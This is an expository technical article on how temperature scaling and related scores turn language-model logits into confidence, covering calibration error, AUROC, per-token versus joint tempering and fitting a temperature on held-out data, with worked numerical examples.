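# Temperature scaling and energy scores as alternatives to softmax confidence in large language models

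## Logits, softmax and what a confidence score must do

A large language model writes text by predicting the next token, a word or a fragment of a word, from the tokens before it. At each step, its final layer gives every token in a fixed vocabulary a raw score, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. People often read the probabilities as confidence and use them to judge whether an answer is safe to use or needs checking. Temperature scaling and energy scores are two attempts to get a better signal from the same raw scores. Temperature scaling divides the scores by a number before softmax. An energy score skips the probabilities and takes the logarithm of a sum over the scores. Both methods became popular in work on classifiers, mainly image classifiers, and researchers have since applied them to language models, usually in the hope of catching false answers without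 looking each one up.

### From logits to probabilities

The raw scores go by the name of logits. A logit can be any real number and means nothing as a percentage. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, softmax gives that token the probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1. This is the same arithmetic that an image classifier performs over its list of categories. As Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, point out, a language model is a classifier whose input is the text so far and whose classes are the tokens of its vocabulary.

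Suppose a model has a vocabulary of only four tokens and assigns them logits of 4, 2, 1 and 0 when asked "What is the capital of France?"

| Token | Logit | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 4 | 54.598 | 0.831 |
| Lyon | 2 | 7.389 | 0.112 |
| Rome | 1 | 2.718 | 0.041 |
| London | 0 | 1.000 | 0.015 |

The exponentials sum to 65.705. The natural logarithm of that sum, about 4.185, is the log-sum-exp of the logits, which is used to compute the energy score. Softmax can also be written in terms of it, since a token's log-probability equals its logit minus the log-sum-exp. For "Paris", the log-probability is 4 − 4.185 = −0.185, and exp(−0.185) is again 0.831. The softmax confidence is the probability of the most likely token, here 0.831.

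Adding 10 to every logit makes them 14, 12, 11 and 10. Each exponential grows by the same factor, which cancels in the division, so the four probabilities stay the same. Because of this property, called shift invariance, the probabilities alone are enough to recover the gaps between logits, but not the logits themselves. The log-sum-exp, however, does change with the shift, rising from 4.185 to 14.185.

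### From tokens to whole answers

A user wants to know whether an answer is right, and an answer usually runs to several tokens. Suppose a model replies "It is Paris", with probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.831 for the three words. The probability of the whole sequence is their product, 0.374. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) explain in *Semantic Uncertainty* that this joint probability shrinks exponentially as the sequence gets longer. Fifty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of about 0.005, from which a reader can learn very little about whether the text is true.

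The usual remedy is to average the log-probabilities instead of adding them. Here the mean is −0.328, which converts back to 0.720, the geometric mean of the three probabilities. Kuhn and colleagues note that this length normalisation has worked well in practice but has little theory behind it. It treats uncertainty as independent of length, which can be a mistake. If the correct reply to a trivia question is normally two words, a rambling reply may be more likely to be wrong.

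Other scores use fewer tokens. One is the lowest token probability, here 0.5, based on the intuition that a single low-confidence token may mark an unreliable output (*Functional Entropy*, 2026). Another is the probability of the token that carries the answer, "Paris", which is 0.831. Weighted scores are a compromise between using every token equally and using only one. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) gives their general form as the product of the token probabilities, each raised to a power that reflects the token's relevance. The same answer from the same model can therefore score 0.37, 0.50, 0.72 or 0.83, and a result reported for "probability" may refer to any of these scores.

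The 0.5 on "It" is also harmless, because the rest of the probability at that step could have gone to "Paris" or "The capital", which lead to the same reply. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London". The two answers that mean Paris total 0.9, though neither exceeds 0.5 alone. Their method, semantic entropy, samples several answers, groups them by meaning and computes the entropy (the spread of probability) over the groups. In this example, grouping cuts the entropy from 0.94 to 0.33.

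Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) had earlier described the same effect in multiple-choice tests in *Surface Form Competition*. Probability that goes to "Bathtub" is unavailable to "Whirlpool bath", even when "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option on the list. The alternatives can also be different correct answers. In an example from *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a Llama 2 model had to name a US president. Its most likely first name received a probability of only 0.377, although Barack Obama and Abraham Lincoln were both acceptable answers. Averaging over the answer does not fix this, because one unusual word can lower the score of a whole response, as *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (2025) warns. A low token probability may reflect ignorance or a choice among several good continuations, and the probability alone is not enough to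 tell which.

### Calibration and error detection

People ask two different things of a confidence score. The first is that its numbers be honest. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition: out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct, and likewise at every other level. This is calibration. The usual measure of its failure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to bin size:

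ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

Suppose a model gives ten answers. Five have confidence 0.9 and four of those are right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1. The other five have confidence 0.6 and two are right, so the gap is 0.2. Each group contains half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15.

For a language model, we must also specify what the confidence is about. Mattei and Loureiro distinguish next-token calibration, which concerns predictions of the next piece of text, from semantic calibration, which concerns whether answers to questions are correct. Good next-token calibration does not guarantee good semantic calibration.

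The score must also put wrong answers below right ones, so that a threshold can separate them. This is error detection, which many papers call discrimination. Its most common measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) write it as the probability that a randomly drawn correct answer has lower uncertainty than a randomly drawn incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

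The ten answers above include six right and four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. The right answer scores higher in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer scores higher in 2. With ties counting half, the AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71. If every 0.9 becomes 0.8 and every 0.6 becomes 0.4, the ECE drops from 0.15 to zero, but the AUROC stays at 0.71 because the order of the answers has not changed. Any rescaling of a finished score that keeps its order leaves the AUROC unchanged. A temperature is applied earlier, to the logits, so it may change it. AUROC also works for scores that are not probabilities, whereas ECE, as *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) observes, needs a scale that can be read as a probability. Energy scores such as −4.185 therefore have to be mapped onto the range from 0 to 1 before their ECE can be computed.

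FPR95 is the share of negatives that a score accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the positives, so lower is better. Suppose the positives are 20 right answers and the negatives are 10 wrong ones. The threshold must accept 19 right answers, and if it also accepts 6 wrong ones, FPR95 is 60%. Papers differ in what they count as a positive. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) uses images of the kind the network trained on as positives and images of some other kind as negatives, so its FPR95 does not measure how often wrong answers are accepted. A score with no information accepts both groups at the same rate, which gives an FPR95 of 95%. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that value, with an AUROC of 50%, for semantic entropy on questions where every sampled answer had the same meaning and the entropy was therefore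 always zero.

A model that assigns 80% confidence to every answer and is right 80% of the time has an ECE of zero. However, its AUROC is 0.5, and its scores are useless for finding errors because they give no reason to check one answer before another. A model that assigns 0.3 to every right answer and 0.2 to every wrong one ranks its answers perfectly but is badly calibrated. Because neither good calibration nor good ranking implies the other, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) insist on measuring both in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*.

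Scores close to the constant score occur in real systems. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) compared several scores on 10,705 answers from one small model with 2 billion parameters. Of these answers, 81% were correct. The last column shows how many answers could skip human review under each score if 95% of those answers had to be correct.

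| Score | ECE | AUROC | Answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.22 | 0.88 | 62.1% |
| Mean log-probability of the answer tokens | 0.11 | 0.80 | 15.4% |
| Separate prompt asking the model to grade the answer | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.5% |
| Confidence that the model writes beside its answer | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.0% |

Someone choosing a method by ECE would pick one from the bottom of this table. The written confidences looked well calibrated because they clustered near the overall accuracy. The trained classifier had the worst ECE, but a standard order-preserving correction cut it from 0.22 to 0.006 without changing the AUROC. Averaging the log-probability over all output tokens, including formatting, lowered its AUROC from 0.80 to 0.64.

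This evidence comes from one model and mostly one dataset, but broader comparisons also find that ECE and AUROC are only weakly correlated. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found correlations that were generally low or close to zero, and *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) reports an average correlation of −0.147 across models. Papers do not always distinguish the two. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma and colleagues describe gains on ranking measures as "better calibration", but ranking measures cannot show calibration.

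Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reviewed published results on factual questions and found that AUROC, which measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones, was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing the error rate to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers meant also withholding 52% of the correct ones. At an AUROC of 0.85, the loss was still about 28%, and it became negligible only from about 0.95. A gain of two or three points of AUROC therefore helps, but most of the loss remains.

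### What the studies count as an error

Every AUROC depends on how the answers were labelled right or wrong. Detection studies mostly use "hallucination" for any answer that their labelling procedure marks as incorrect, though Yona and colleagues would reserve the word for errors stated without due qualification. Some studies accept an answer if its similarity to a reference text exceeds a cut-off. Ma and colleagues, in the paper with the president example, use a cut-off of 0.5 on BLEURT, a learned measure of textual similarity. Others use ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share, with cut-offs that Santilli and colleagues found to vary from study to study. Still others ask a second language model to judge.

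A confidence score's AUROC can depend heavily on how answers are labelled as correct or incorrect. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested perplexity, which ranks answers exactly as mean log-probability does, on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's replies to real search questions. The AUROC was 0.852 with ROUGE-L labels, but 0.584 when GPT-4o mini judged the answers and refusals counted as hallucinations. For a Llama model on the same questions, it fell only from 0.709 to 0.700, so subtracting a fixed amount would not correct ROUGE-L results.

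One cause, according to Santilli and colleagues, is that raw sequence probability and some overlap measures both favour short answers, so the two can agree for reasons unrelated to truth. They prove that a bias shared by the score and the label systematically distorts AUROC, while labelling errors unrelated to the score only add noise. Language-model judges agreed best with human annotations of 450 answers and were the least sensitive to length.

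Other studies test whether false statements can be detected in text the model did not write, which is a different task from detecting errors in its own answers. *HD-NDEs* (2025) used GPT-4o to turn true statements into false ones by changing a few words, then measured how six other models processed both versions. Average token probability was nearly useless for telling the two apart, with AUROCs from 49% to 61% across four sets of statements.

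### The complaint against softmax confidence

Critics of softmax confidence make two charges that are easily confused. The first is that networks are overconfident. Guo and colleagues found that a modern 110-layer image network had an average confidence well above its accuracy, while the two were close in an older five-layer network. The second is that softmax confidence can fail to separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Liu and colleagues show a network trained on small pictures of animals and vehicles giving a confidence of 0.99 to a photograph of a house number and 1.0 to a picture of the kind it was trained on.

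The other criticism of softmax is that it discards the overall size of the logits. In *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, Ma and colleagues point out that logits of 20 and 18 give the same probabilities, 0.88 and 0.12, as logits of 30 and 28. They argue that the higher pair reflects more evidence from training. In their illustration, a model trained on a question three times, with a different answer each time, ends up with the same probabilities as a model trained on it 3,000 times with the same three answers, even though the second model has much more evidence for them.

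Softmax provably discards the common level of the logits, but it is only a hypothesis that keeping this level would help. It might track familiarity with a question, or something irrelevant to whether the answer is true. This criticism of softmax also needs a different test from the criticism that it is overconfident. Overconfidence is a failure of calibration, and a remedy succeeds if confidence comes to match accuracy on new questions. The criticism about the discarded level mainly concerns error detection. It holds up only if a score that keeps the level ranks right answers above wrong ones better than softmax confidence does, on the same answers and labels.

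## What dividing logits by a temperature does to probabilities

Temperature scaling changes a model's confidence with a single number. It divides every logit by a positive temperature T before softmax, so that token i receives the probability

pᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At T = 1 this is ordinary softmax. Many papers instead multiply the logits by the inverse temperature, β = 1/T. The term "temperature" comes from statistical physics, where, as Mattei and Loureiro explain, the same formula gives the probability that a system at a given temperature occupies a state with energy −zᵢ.

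The question about the capital of France, with its logits of 4, 2, 1 and 0, gives these probabilities at three temperatures:

| Token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.979 | 0.831 | 0.579 |
| Lyon | 0.018 | 0.112 | 0.213 |
| Rome | 0.002 | 0.041 | 0.129 |
| London | 0.0003 | 0.015 | 0.078 |

Dividing logits by a temperature T flattens the distribution when T is above 1 and sharpens it when T is below 1. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities is e^(d/T), where d is the difference between their logits. If the logit for Paris is 2 higher than the logit for Lyon, Paris is e² = 7.4 times as likely as Lyon at T = 1, e¹ = 2.7 times at T = 2 and e⁴ = 54.6 times at T = 0.5.

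### The same operation on probabilities

Many interfaces to language models return log-probabilities and keep the logits hidden. This is no obstacle, because tempering the logits amounts to raising each original probability to the power 1/T and renormalising:

pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Log-probabilities differ from logits only by a constant that all tokens share, and this constant cancels in softmax even after division by T. Dividing logits by T therefore has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. At T = 2, this means taking square roots. The square roots of the four original probabilities are 0.912, 0.335, 0.203 and 0.123, which sum to 1.574, so the largest probability becomes 0.912/1.574, which is again 0.579.

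It follows that temperature cannot bring back the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards.

The sum in the denominator needs every token, but some interfaces return only the few most likely ones. If only Paris and Lyon were visible in the example, renormalising over those two at T = 2 would give Paris a probability of 0.731 instead of 0.579. At T = 0.5 the error nearly vanishes (0.982 instead of 0.979) because the missing tokens have almost no weight. Truncated lists therefore distort the probabilities most at high temperatures, which are the ones used to correct an overconfident model.

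### Entropy and spread

As T approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. If several tokens tie for most likely, they split the probability equally. As T grows without limit, the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities approaches 1, so the distribution approaches uniform. The probability of each of the four cities then approaches 0.25, and that of each token in a vocabulary of 100,000 approaches 0.00001.

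Between these limits, the entropy of the distribution rises steadily with temperature. In the example it is 0.110 nats (the unit that natural logarithms give) at T = 0.5, 0.595 at T = 1 and 1.110 at T = 2, with a ceiling of 1.386 for four equally likely tokens. Mattei and Loureiro give a short proof. Write E[z] for the average logit, weighting each token by its current probability, and log Z for the log-sum-exp of the logits times β. The entropy is then

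H = log Z − β E[z]

The derivative of log Z with respect to β is E[z], and the derivative of E[z] is the variance of the logits, Var(z), under the same weights. The two E[z] terms cancel, which leaves

dH/dβ = −β Var(z)

A variance is never negative, so entropy falls as β rises (that is, as the temperature drops) unless all the logits are equal, in which case it stays constant. The formula also gives how fast entropy falls. In the example, the variance at T = 1 is 0.898, so raising β by 0.1 should lower the entropy by about 0.09. The exact calculation gives a fall from 0.595 to 0.510.

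Entropy is only one measure of spread, and a sceptic might ask whether another would disagree. None of the usual ones does. Dabah and Tirer (2024), in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, prove that raising the temperature lowers the combined probability of the top L classes, whatever L is. In the example:

| Combined probability | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
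| Top token | 0.979 | 0.831 | 0.579 |
| Top two | 0.997 | 0.943 | 0.792 |
| Top three | 0.9997 | 0.985 | 0.922 |

Mathematicians describe this relation by saying that the cooler distribution majorises the hotter one. This is stronger than a statement about entropy alone, because it implies that entropy and common related measures all change in the same direction. Mattei and Loureiro trace the result to 1965 work on matrices.

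Dividing logits by a temperature above 1 makes the distribution for each input more even, but it can make the average over inputs less even. Suppose a model answers three yes-or-no questions with probabilities of "yes" of 0.99, 0.255 and 0.255, which average 0.50. At T = 2 the probabilities become 0.909, 0.369 and 0.369. Each is closer to 0.50 than before, but their average has risen to 0.55.

Among all distributions with a given entropy, the closest to the original is always a tempered version of it, as long as the original has a single most likely token. Closeness here means a small Kullback-Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. At a fixed entropy, minimising this divergence means maximising the average logit, which tempering does. In the example, setting T = 2 raises the entropy from 0.595 to 1.110 nats, with a divergence of 0.203 from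 the original. Mixing in a uniform distribution with a weight of about 40% gives the same entropy but a divergence of 0.225.

This is a good argument for temperature scaling if the aim is to change the model's predictions as little as possible. It doesn't establish which entropy is right, and it depends on the choice of divergence. Mattei and Loureiro note that temperature scaling is generally not the best option under other measures of distance.

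### Why confidence can change order between positions

Dividing all the logits by the same positive temperature never changes the ranking of tokens at a single position. A classifier's accuracy is therefore the same at every temperature. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other linear adjustment of the logits is guaranteed to keep the top choice.

Temperature can change how answers rank by confidence, as two positions in a text show. In case A, the top token has a probability of 0.50 and fifty others have 0.01 each. In case B, the top token has 0.55, one other token has 0.45, and the rest have negligible probability.

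| Confidence in the top token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Case A (fifty weak rivals) | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Case B (one strong rival) | 0.60 | 0.55 |

At T = 1 the model is more confident in case B (0.55) than in case A (0.50), but at T = 0.5 it is much more confident in case A (about 0.98, against 0.60 in case B). Setting T = 0.5 squares each probability and then renormalizes. In case A, squaring reduces the top probability from 0.50 to 0.25 and each of the fifty alternatives from 0.01 to 0.0001, so the alternatives together total only 0.005. In case B, squaring 0.55 and 0.45 gives 0.3025 and 0.2025, which are still close.

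Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, write the confidence in a form that shows what is going on:

confidence = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−gapⱼ/T))

The sum runs over the rivals, and gapⱼ is the top logit minus the logit of rival j. At low temperatures the smallest gap dominates the sum, so the ranking of positions by confidence follows the top logit's lead over the runner-up. At very high temperatures every exponential is close to 1 − gapⱼ/T, so the ranking follows the average lead over the whole vocabulary. Raising the temperature moves the ranking from the first criterion towards the second.

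Changing the temperature can change which input gets the higher confidence. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with three classes, where one input has logits of −2, −3 and −3 and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. The first input's top logit leads the runner-up by 1 and the second's by 0.1, but the average lead over the other two classes is 1 for the first and 1.55 for the second. At T = 1 the first input has the higher top probability, 0.576 to 0.512. At T = 3 the second does, 0.428 to 0.411. The order can change more than once as the temperature rises. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with three images and four classes, where the confidence ranking is B, A, C at T = 0.3; A, B, C at T = 1; and A, C, B at T = 3.

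When the softmax covers only two options, such as "yes" and "no", a larger gap between their logits means higher confidence at every temperature. Changing the temperature therefore changes the confidence values but not how answers to different questions rank by confidence.

### What reordering does to AUROC

AUROC depends only on how the confidence scores order the cases. With three or more options, changing the temperature can change that order, so it can raise or lower AUROC. Lowering T to 0.5 corrects the order of cases A and B if the answer in A is right and the one in B is wrong, but it reverses a correct order if A is wrong and B is right, because dividing by T doesn't take into account which answer is right.

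Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are very rare, because the confidence curves of two inputs cross only at isolated temperatures, if at all. I think this undercounts swaps because it considers only the pairs that tie at one exact temperature.

Two cases swap order when their curves cross and stay swapped afterwards, so any pair whose curves cross once between 1 and T is in the opposite order at T. The curves for cases A and B cross at about T = 0.95, and the new order holds at every lower temperature.

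Rabanser and Papernot compared their classifiers with a perfect ordering, which would accept every right answer before any wrong one. On Gemma 3 4B, a small language model from Google, a fitted temperature lowered the ECE on two multiple-choice tests but did not change the model's distance from the perfect ordering. By contrast, *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) found changes in AUROC across a large collection of image classifiers. The models whose AUROC improved tended to have a fitted temperature below 1, and their ECE did not necessarily improve too.

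Extreme temperatures can make confidence worse at detecting errors. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) applied a temperature of about 15 to the logits of networks trained by predictive coding, an alternative to the usual training method. The AUROC for error detection fell from 0.841 to 0.789. Most of the drop came between T = 1 and T = 10, and then the AUROC levelled off. The formula for confidence predicts this, because at high temperatures the ranking of predictions settles into the order of the top logit's average lead over the others and then stops changing. These were not language models, so the size of the drop may not carry over.

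A high temperature can still help detect unfamiliar inputs. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) found that a sufficiently large T made softmax scores better at separating familiar images from unfamiliar ones, though raising T further had little effect once it was very large. The top logit's average lead over all classes may be a good sign of familiarity but a poor sign of correctness, so a temperature that suits one purpose need not suit the other.

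The same mechanism affects any rule that applies one threshold to many inputs. Conformal prediction, for instance, replaces a single answer with a set of candidates that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Dabah and Tirer tested it on an image classifier with 100 classes and a fitted temperature of 1.524. One common method adds up probabilities from the top class downwards until it reaches a threshold, and its average set grew from 5.31 to 9.14 classes after temperature scaling. A simpler method keeps every class above a fixed probability, and its average set fell from 1.62 to 1.57 classes. Temperature scaling did not change the order of the classes for any image.

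### Whole sequences

The probability of a complete answer is the product of its token probabilities, and a temperature can be applied to it in two ways. Joint tempering raises the probability of every complete sequence to the power 1/T and renormalises over all sequences. Per-token tempering raises the token probabilities to the power 1/T and renormalises separately at every step. Language models use per-token tempering because the denominator in joint tempering is infeasible to compute. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it has 10¹⁰⁰ terms for answers of twenty tokens.

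The two do not give the same distribution. Under per-token tempering, a sequence x has the probability

p(x)^(1/T) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

where Zₜ is the sum of the tempered weights at step t. Joint tempering has the same numerator but divides by one constant. As *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out, the two agree only if the product of the Zs is the same for every sequence. In general it is not, because each Z depends on the words that came before.

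In *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023) call per-token tempering "myopic" and give the example of a model that must choose an action. The model gives a probability of 0.3 each to "tap cabinet", "tap door" and "close door", and 0.1 to irrelevant replies. Lowering the temperature should remove the irrelevant replies and leave the three actions equally likely. But two of the actions begin with "tap", so the first word is "tap" with probability 0.6 and "close" with probability 0.3. Per-token tempering at T = 0.5 squares these probabilities, which makes "tap" four times as likely as "close". As T approaches 0, so does the probability of "close door", although it was originally as likely as each of the other two actions.

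*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) explains the difference in terms of the order of operations: per-token tempering adds the probabilities of a word's continuations and then raises the sum to a power, while joint tempering raises each probability to the power first and then adds. In the example, per-token tempering gives "tap" the weight (0.3 + 0.3)² = 0.36, while joint tempering gives it 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. "Close" gets 0.09 either way, so joint tempering keeps the proper ratio of two to one. Compared with joint tempering, per-token tempering favours words that lead to many mediocre continuations over words that lead to a few very likely ones. To apply joint tempering exactly, a model would have to look ahead. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) derives the correction each token would need, which measures the total tempered probability of all the completions the token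 leaves open.

Karan and Du also tested whether the difference matters in practice. They approximated joint tempering by repeatedly regenerating part of an answer and accepting or rejecting the new version based on its likelihood. On 500 competition mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 49.6% right with ordinary sampling, 69.0% with a low per-token temperature and 74.8% with the approximation to joint tempering. Across three models and four tests, the approximation beat the low per-token temperature in 11 of 12 comparisons. By their estimate, it generated almost nine times as many tokens on the mathematics problems. These figures measure answer quality and do not show that jointly tempered probabilities would flag wrong answers better.

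### When a lower temperature raises entropy

With per-token tempering, a lower temperature also does not always mean lower entropy. Mattei and Loureiro show this with a toy model that writes two tokens, each either 0 or 1. The first token is 1 with probability 0.51. If it is 1, the second token is also 1 with probability 0.51. If it is 0, the second token is 1 with probability only 0.01.

The entropy of the pair is the entropy of the first token plus the average entropy of the second. Working it out for both kinds of tempering gives:

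| T | Chance that the first token is 1 (per-token) | Entropy, per-token tempering | Entropy, joint tempering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.505 | 1.194 | 1.210 |
| 1 | 0.510 | 1.074 | 1.074 |
| 0.5 | 0.520 | 1.053 | 0.898 |
| 0.1 | 0.599 | 1.077 | 0.024 |

As the temperature T decreases, the entropy under joint tempering keeps falling. Under per-token tempering, it falls to 1.053 nats at T = 0.5, then rises to 1.077 nats at T = 0.1, slightly above its value at T = 1. It drops to zero only at still lower temperatures.

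The cause is the first token. Cooling makes a 1 more likely, and a 1 leads to the branch where the second token is close to a coin toss. At T = 0.1 the model enters that branch 60% of the time, up from 52% at T = 0.5. The second token has become a little more predictable within the branch, with an entropy of 0.674 instead of 0.692 nats, but this is too small a change to make up for the extra visits. The branch that starts with 0 contributes almost nothing at either temperature. (Mattei and Loureiro's verbal explanation has the two branches the wrong way round, but their parameters and their formula lead to this account.)

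Temperature cannot reorder the tokens at one position, but the toy model shows that it can reorder complete answers to the same question, which matters for confidence. The model's most likely sequence is 00, with a probability of 0.49 × 0.99 = 0.485, against 0.260 for 11. As the temperature falls, joint tempering concentrates probability on 00. Per-token tempering concentrates it on 11 instead, because it favors the more likely first token, and below about T = 0.083 it makes 11 more probable than 00.

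The entropy rises by only 0.024 nats, in a model built to produce the rise, and Mattei and Loureiro leave its relevance to real language models to future work. Still, the example shows that lowering the temperature does not always reduce entropy, so anyone who uses semantic entropy or another measure based on the spread of sampled answers cannot assume that a lower temperature will shrink that spread.

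### Sampling temperature and fitted temperature

Most people who use language models know temperature as a setting that makes the text more or less varied. The user picks this sampling temperature by hand, and it changes which tokens the model produces, and therefore the answers and how many of them are right. A fitted temperature is estimated from labelled examples so that confidence matches accuracy. It changes the score attached to an answer but not the answer.

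Sampling temperature and calibration temperature both divide the logits before the softmax, but they serve different purposes and need not be equal. A system can generate its answers at a sampling temperature of 0.7 and compute their confidence at a fitted calibration temperature of 1.5. A sampling temperature that produces good text is no evidence that the probabilities at that temperature are well calibrated.

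Confusing the sampling temperature with a fitted temperature can make a confidence score meaningless. If software reports probabilities after dividing by the sampling temperature, the confidence in "Paris" will be 0.979, 0.831 or 0.579 depending on a setting the user may have chosen for style. A sampling temperature of 0 by convention means always taking the most likely token. Every token the model produces then has a tempered probability of 1, barring ties, so right and wrong answers get the same score. The confidence has to come from the original distribution or from one with a fitted temperature.

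## Fitting one temperature so that confidence matches accuracy

A fitted temperature comes from a short procedure that leaves the model itself untouched:

1. Set aside labelled examples that the model did not train on.
2. Run the model on them once, and record its logits and the right answer for each.
3. Find the T that gives the lowest average cross-entropy.
4. Divide the logits of every new input by that T before softmax.

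Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. Over n held-out examples, where yᵢ is the right answer to example i, the average is

L(β) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p_β(yᵢ)

with β = 1/T as before. An answer that turns out right after the model gave it a probability of 0.20 costs 1.61, and one that had only 0.05 costs 3.00, so confident mistakes are expensive. Cross-entropy is also a proper loss, which means that no set of stated probabilities does better in the long run than the true frequencies.

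Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, always with 95% confidence, and is right 80% of the time. The gap between its two logits is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. A confidence of 80% needs a gap of ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39, so T must be 2.94/1.39, or about 2.12.

| | T = 1 | T = 2.12 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| ECE | 0.15 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.640 | 0.500 |
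| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The result is the constant 80% score from earlier, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help find errors. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why by splitting the loss into calibration error, which the best possible recalibration would remove, and refinement error, which would remain. Here the calibration error is 0.140 and the refinement error is 0.500. Someone who knew only that the model is right 80% of the time would also have a loss of 0.500.

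Real two-option tasks behave the same way. *Safety-Flag* (2026) fitted temperatures between 2.7 and 9.0 to language models that moderate content. This cut their ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 and left the order of the items unchanged. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), which studied the classification of image pixels, found that temperature scaling did not help choose which cases to defer.

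### Why the search finds a single best value

The log-probability of the right answer is β times its logit, minus log Z. As in the entropy proof, the derivative of log Z is the average logit E[z], so the slope of the loss is

dL/dβ = average over examples of (E[z] − z of the right answer)

Suppose the two logits in the example are 2.94 and 0. The right answer has an average logit of 0.80 × 2.94 = 2.36, but the average expected under the model's probabilities is 0.95 × 2.94 = 2.80. The slope is therefore +0.44, so the loss falls as β falls and the temperature should go up. The second derivative is the average variance of the logits, which is never negative, so the loss is convex in β and a search cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one. The loss is not convex in T, but it still has only one minimum. Guo and colleagues found it in about ten iterations, which took a fraction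 of a second.

At the minimum the slope is zero, so the two average logits are equal. Mattei and Loureiro show that this is equivalent to the observed cross-entropy loss on the held-out set matching the average entropy of the model's predictions. That entropy is the loss we would expect if right answers occurred as often as the model's probabilities imply. For the yes-or-no model, the observed loss at T = 1 is 0.640 and the expected loss is only 0.199. At T = 2.12 both are 0.500.

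The fit fails when the held-out set contains no errors. Every right answer then already has the highest logit, so lowering T always lowers the loss, and the best T is zero. This gives the model 100% confidence in every answer, which would be correct only if it were never wrong. More often, the held-out set is just too small. A model with 95% accuracy gets 20 random examples all right 36% of the time.

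Mattei and Loureiro suggest capping β at 1, so that scaling can never make the model more confident. Berta and colleagues use a form of Laplace smoothing, which in its simplest version counts one extra success and one extra failure. If the yes-or-no model got ten out of ten, smoothing would put its accuracy at 11/12 and T at 1.23. If the model were right only 40% of the time, T would instead grow towards infinity, because no positive temperature could bring its confidence below 50%.

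### Other criteria for the same number

*Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2023) sets T so that average confidence equals accuracy on the held-out set, rather than minimizing cross-entropy. Average confidence falls steadily as T rises, so repeatedly halving a search interval finds this T.

Suppose each question has two options, and an answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Expectation consistency picks the temperature at which the differences between score and confidence add up to zero. Minimising cross-entropy does the same after multiplying each difference by the answer's logit gap, so answers with large gaps count for more. If all the gaps are equal, both methods give the same temperature, which is 2.12 in the yes-or-no example.

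Clarté and colleagues found little difference between ordinary temperature scaling and expectation consistency on real images. Over eight combinations of network and dataset, the two temperatures differed by at most 0.14 and the resulting ECEs by at most half a percentage point. Expectation consistency did better on artificial data whose labels did not follow the softmax-like curve that cross-entropy assumes. In one such test, ordinary temperature scaling lowered the ECE from 2.1% to 1.2%, and expectation consistency lowered it to 1.0%.

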